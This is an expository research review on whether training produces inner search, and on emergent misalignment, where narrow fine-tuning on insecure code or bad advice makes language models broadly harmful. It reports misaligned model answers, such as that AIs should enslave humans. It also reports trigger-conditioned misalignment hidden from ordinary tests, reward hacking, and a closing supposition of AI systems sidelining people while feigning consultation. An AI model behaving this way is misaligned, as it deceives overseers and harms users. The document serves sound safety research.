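An agent would have a goal in a stronger sense if it contained an objective and searched for actions that achieve it. Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training may produce such agents. They reasoned that some tasks are so varied that a fixed list of good responses would be enormous. Training tends to favour simple procedures, and a search procedure is much shorter than a list of all the responses it would find. It also needs less stored knowledge, because it can work out the important features of a new situation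 when it arises. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* quotes this reasoning and disputes it.

Varied training data can prevent a network from relying on memorised responses, but it may not make search the likely replacement. Small transformers trained on many Markov chains learned to count rather than search, and language models still seem to do arithmetic with narrow heuristics despite training on extremely varied text.

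Search is also simple only in that its description is short, and a short program can need a lot of computation. The essay's example is *bogosort*, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and in the essay's example it can take at most 50 steps in sequence. Any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct rule. A 50-layer network that solves mazes by spreading out from the exit, one square per layer, can't trace a path longer than 50 squares, however short the program is. This limit matters less for language models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because each new word gives them another pass through the network.

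The essay allows for exceptions. Training might produce search rather than a direct rule in random mazes, which have few regularities for such a rule to exploit, or under future methods that force networks to be compact. The essay's argument also doesn't apply to *control*. A thermostat compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference, without considering alternatives. A network could have an objective in this sense without ever searching.

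One reader replied that search needn't mean checking thousands of candidates. People solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies, and this reader defines search as any general method that takes a description of a problem and returns a plan. The objection about computation is much weaker under this wider definition, but it is also harder to say what researchers should look for inside a network. They could look for a part that holds the objective and check whether changing it redirects the behaviour. However, replacing the task vector redirected Gibson and colleagues' networks even though they were only looking up a table, so a positive result would not establish search.

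Goal misgeneralisation can occur however this dispute ends. An agent that jumps over obstacles and otherwise runs right would miss the coin without any search, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate learned search. A defender of the argument could reply that an agent would need search to be capable enough to do serious harm. Even then, a few simple rules could determine when the agent starts a powerful search and for what, and those rules, rather than the search itself, could generalise badly. No experiment here tests either claim in a highly capable agent.

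### Emergent misalignment

Language models give clearer evidence that narrow training can have broad effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On new coding requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

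Emergent misalignment differs from ordinary loss of safety training. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues also distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation, because the harmful answers don't serve any one goal. It is therefore evidence about how widely a learned tendency spreads, not evidence that the model has acquired a plan.

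The misalignment didn't require earlier training as an assistant either. After fine-tuning on insecure code, a Qwen model that had previously only learned to predict text gave misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues embedded the questions in a programming task. The exact rate of misaligned answers is uncertain because an answer in code can be both insecure and hostile.

They also tested whether stopping training early would leave a model with only the narrow skill. In another Qwen model, the ability to write insecure code diverged from a control model's before about step 40, and misalignment began to diverge at around that step. Both then kept increasing, so there was no obvious point at which the model had finished learning the task but was not yet misaligned.

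Misaligned answers were more common in more capable models, rising from almost none in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1. Other researchers found that the rate increased with model size in two of three families of open models, but not in Gemma. Extending this trend to today's strongest models would be speculative. Betley and colleagues also warn that answers to their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

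### Narrow and general solutions

At least two changes to a model would fit the insecure-code data. One makes its answers harmful only on coding requests, and the other makes them harmful in general. If $v$ is a harmful tendency and $h(x)$ is a signal that is 1 for coding requests and 0 otherwise, the narrow change adds $h(x)\,v$ and the general change adds $v$. Every fine-tuning example is a coding request, so $h(x) = 1$ throughout and both changes give the same training loss.

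Soligo, Turner and colleagues have argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). One possible reason is that the narrow solution is less efficient, because it also has to connect $h$ to the output, which probably takes more weight. If so, penalizing changes in the model's answers to unrelated questions could keep it in the narrow solution. Without that penalty, further training should move it towards the general solution, though a barrier of high loss between the two could prevent this.

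Models seem to learn something between these extremes. Li and colleagues recorded each base model's internal activity on the fine-tuning prompts, averaged it, and measured how far 822 other prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. They used the best layer in each model, but found the pattern across many layers. In the notation above, $h(x)$ would fall gradually with distance instead of dropping from 1 to 0.

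The form of a question can also bring it closer to the training data. Betley and colleagues found that their models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in Python code. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

Distance explains much less when a question's meaning stays the same. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, which changed the harmfulness of the answers considerably. The correlation with distance was only −0.06 to −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores on other prompts correlated more strongly, at 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it requires a model that has already gone through the fine-tuning.

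Broad misbehaviour can also follow from *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting loopholes instead of doing the task as intended. Li and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who observed emergent misalignment from reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Betley and colleagues cite a related finding in models that learned to exploit harmless tasks. Here too, a narrow solution that exploits only these loopholes would be enough to earn the training reward.

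### Changing which solution a model learns

Fine-tuning on the same insecure code can have a different effect if the user's request changes. In their earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The models did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content.

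If a user asks for a security flaw, fine-tuning has less to change, because a helpful model should already be fairly likely to supply one. The loss starts lower, so the gradient reinforces a harmful tendency less, much as a network that already classifies confidently by colour gets little gradient for learning shape. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure gradients.

*Inoculation prompting* applies the idea deliberately. Developers who can't remove a bad behaviour from their training data add an instruction that asks for it, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to follow the instruction rather than to behave badly on its own. The security class result is evidence for the principle, but the requests in that case gave a legitimate reason.

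The model may learn to behave badly only under a particular condition. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues included a trigger in the requests that had insecure answers. The resulting models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so ordinary tests would have missed the misalignment. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Dubiński and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, which argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. Tests of inoculation should therefore include prompts that resemble the training instruction.

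Developers can also add examples on which the harmful solution fails. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. Preventing it therefore took more than 25% good examples, far above the 2% of levels with a moved coin that helped in CoinRun. This may be because a good answer to one request doesn't contradict a harmful tendency on another as directly as a moved coin contradicts running right. Further training on a smaller number of benign examples also reduced the misalignment, even when they came from a different domain.

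### Do misaligned models share a mechanism?

If fine-tuning on different topics strengthens the same general mechanism, the resulting models should rely on some of the same parts. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with about 3 billion weights, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they estimated a direction in the model's activity that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones, then ranked 368 attention heads by how much each head moved the original model's activity in that direction.

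Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. For random choices, the expected number would be about 0.001, although heads in some layers may be more likely to rank highly whatever the topic. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output. As a control, they did the same for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The shares of misaligned answers were:

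| Fine-tuning data | All heads intact | Top five replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter, but they are only part of the mechanism, since some misalignment remained without their contributions. Moving the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another restored between 59% and 119% of their original effect on average, which suggests that these heads function similarly in each model. The test used only nine prompts, and the transfer measured a preference between fixed answers rather than what the models wrote.

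But all three datasets contained advice, so the overlap may depend on that format. Li and colleagues compared misalignment directions in an Olmo model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between the directions for medical and financial advice was 0.77 on average, while the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the same direction from the insecure-code model raised that model's rate to 15.28%. A single general mechanism for harmful answers would not easily explain that result.

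Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of an evil persona. When they told the original models to act evil, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the results varied widely between models. The instruction gave −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as fine-tuning did, and +0.69 in Gemma. The comparison is evidence against a single persona that applies equally to every prompt, but it doesn't rule out persona-related features as part of the mechanism.

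Harmless details of the data can also mislead researchers about how easily misalignment goes away. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They reproduced emergent misalignment in the first phase, but just 40 safe examples made most of it disappear, and it seemed not to return when training on risky advice resumed.

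But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight updates, which earlier researchers had linked to the change. It appeared in the first phase but not in the later ones. These results don't establish whether fine-tuning had only put a wrapper around an older mechanism.

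### Could the intended solution be the more complex one?

In CoinRun, running right was probably the easier rule to learn. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that AI systems could similarly learn a simpler rule when developers train them to follow human values, which involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions. A system that follows the simpler rule might behave correctly on most training examples, even if perfect training would favour the intended behaviour.

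They base the argument on free energy, which weighs a solution's loss against its complexity λ. Suppose a simple rule differs from the intended behaviour on 1 in 10,000 training examples, and its loss is 5 higher on each of those. Its average loss is then 0.0005 higher. If its λ is 100 lower, an ideal Bayesian reasoner would prefer the simple rule until it had seen about 3 million examples. If the two solutions differed on 1 in 100 examples, the reasoner would switch after about 20,000. If they never differed, as when the coin is always at the end, no amount of data would favour the intended behaviour.

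The same calculation can favour good behaviour. In Carroll and colleagues' networks, the simpler solution was the one that generalised to new tasks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give reasons to expect human values to be complex, but they do not estimate λ for an aligned and a misaligned language model. They also acknowledge that gradient descent may not reach the solution that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would choose.

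One objection is that a pretrained model may already represent most of the distinctions relevant to human values, so fine-tuning might only have to connect them to its answers. Betley and colleagues cite evidence that a rank-one adapter, a tiny change to the weights, can produce broad misalignment. Another small change might likewise produce broadly good behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves note that fine-tuning is surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants, though they add that further training can easily undo its safety effects. The calculation depends on the complexity of the remaining change for that particular model, which could be much lower than the complexity of human values.

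The argument has also been extended to more capable systems, but nobody has measured these examples as researchers measured CoinRun. A system might learn that certain subgoals are useful for almost any aim, or that human decisions are often worse than its own, and come to sideline people while appearing to consult them. A more testable concern is that compression could remove rare exceptions before common behaviour, because it gives up some accuracy for simplicity. Developers often compress models to run on phones or robots, so researchers could check this by comparing existing models' answers on rare cases before and after compression.
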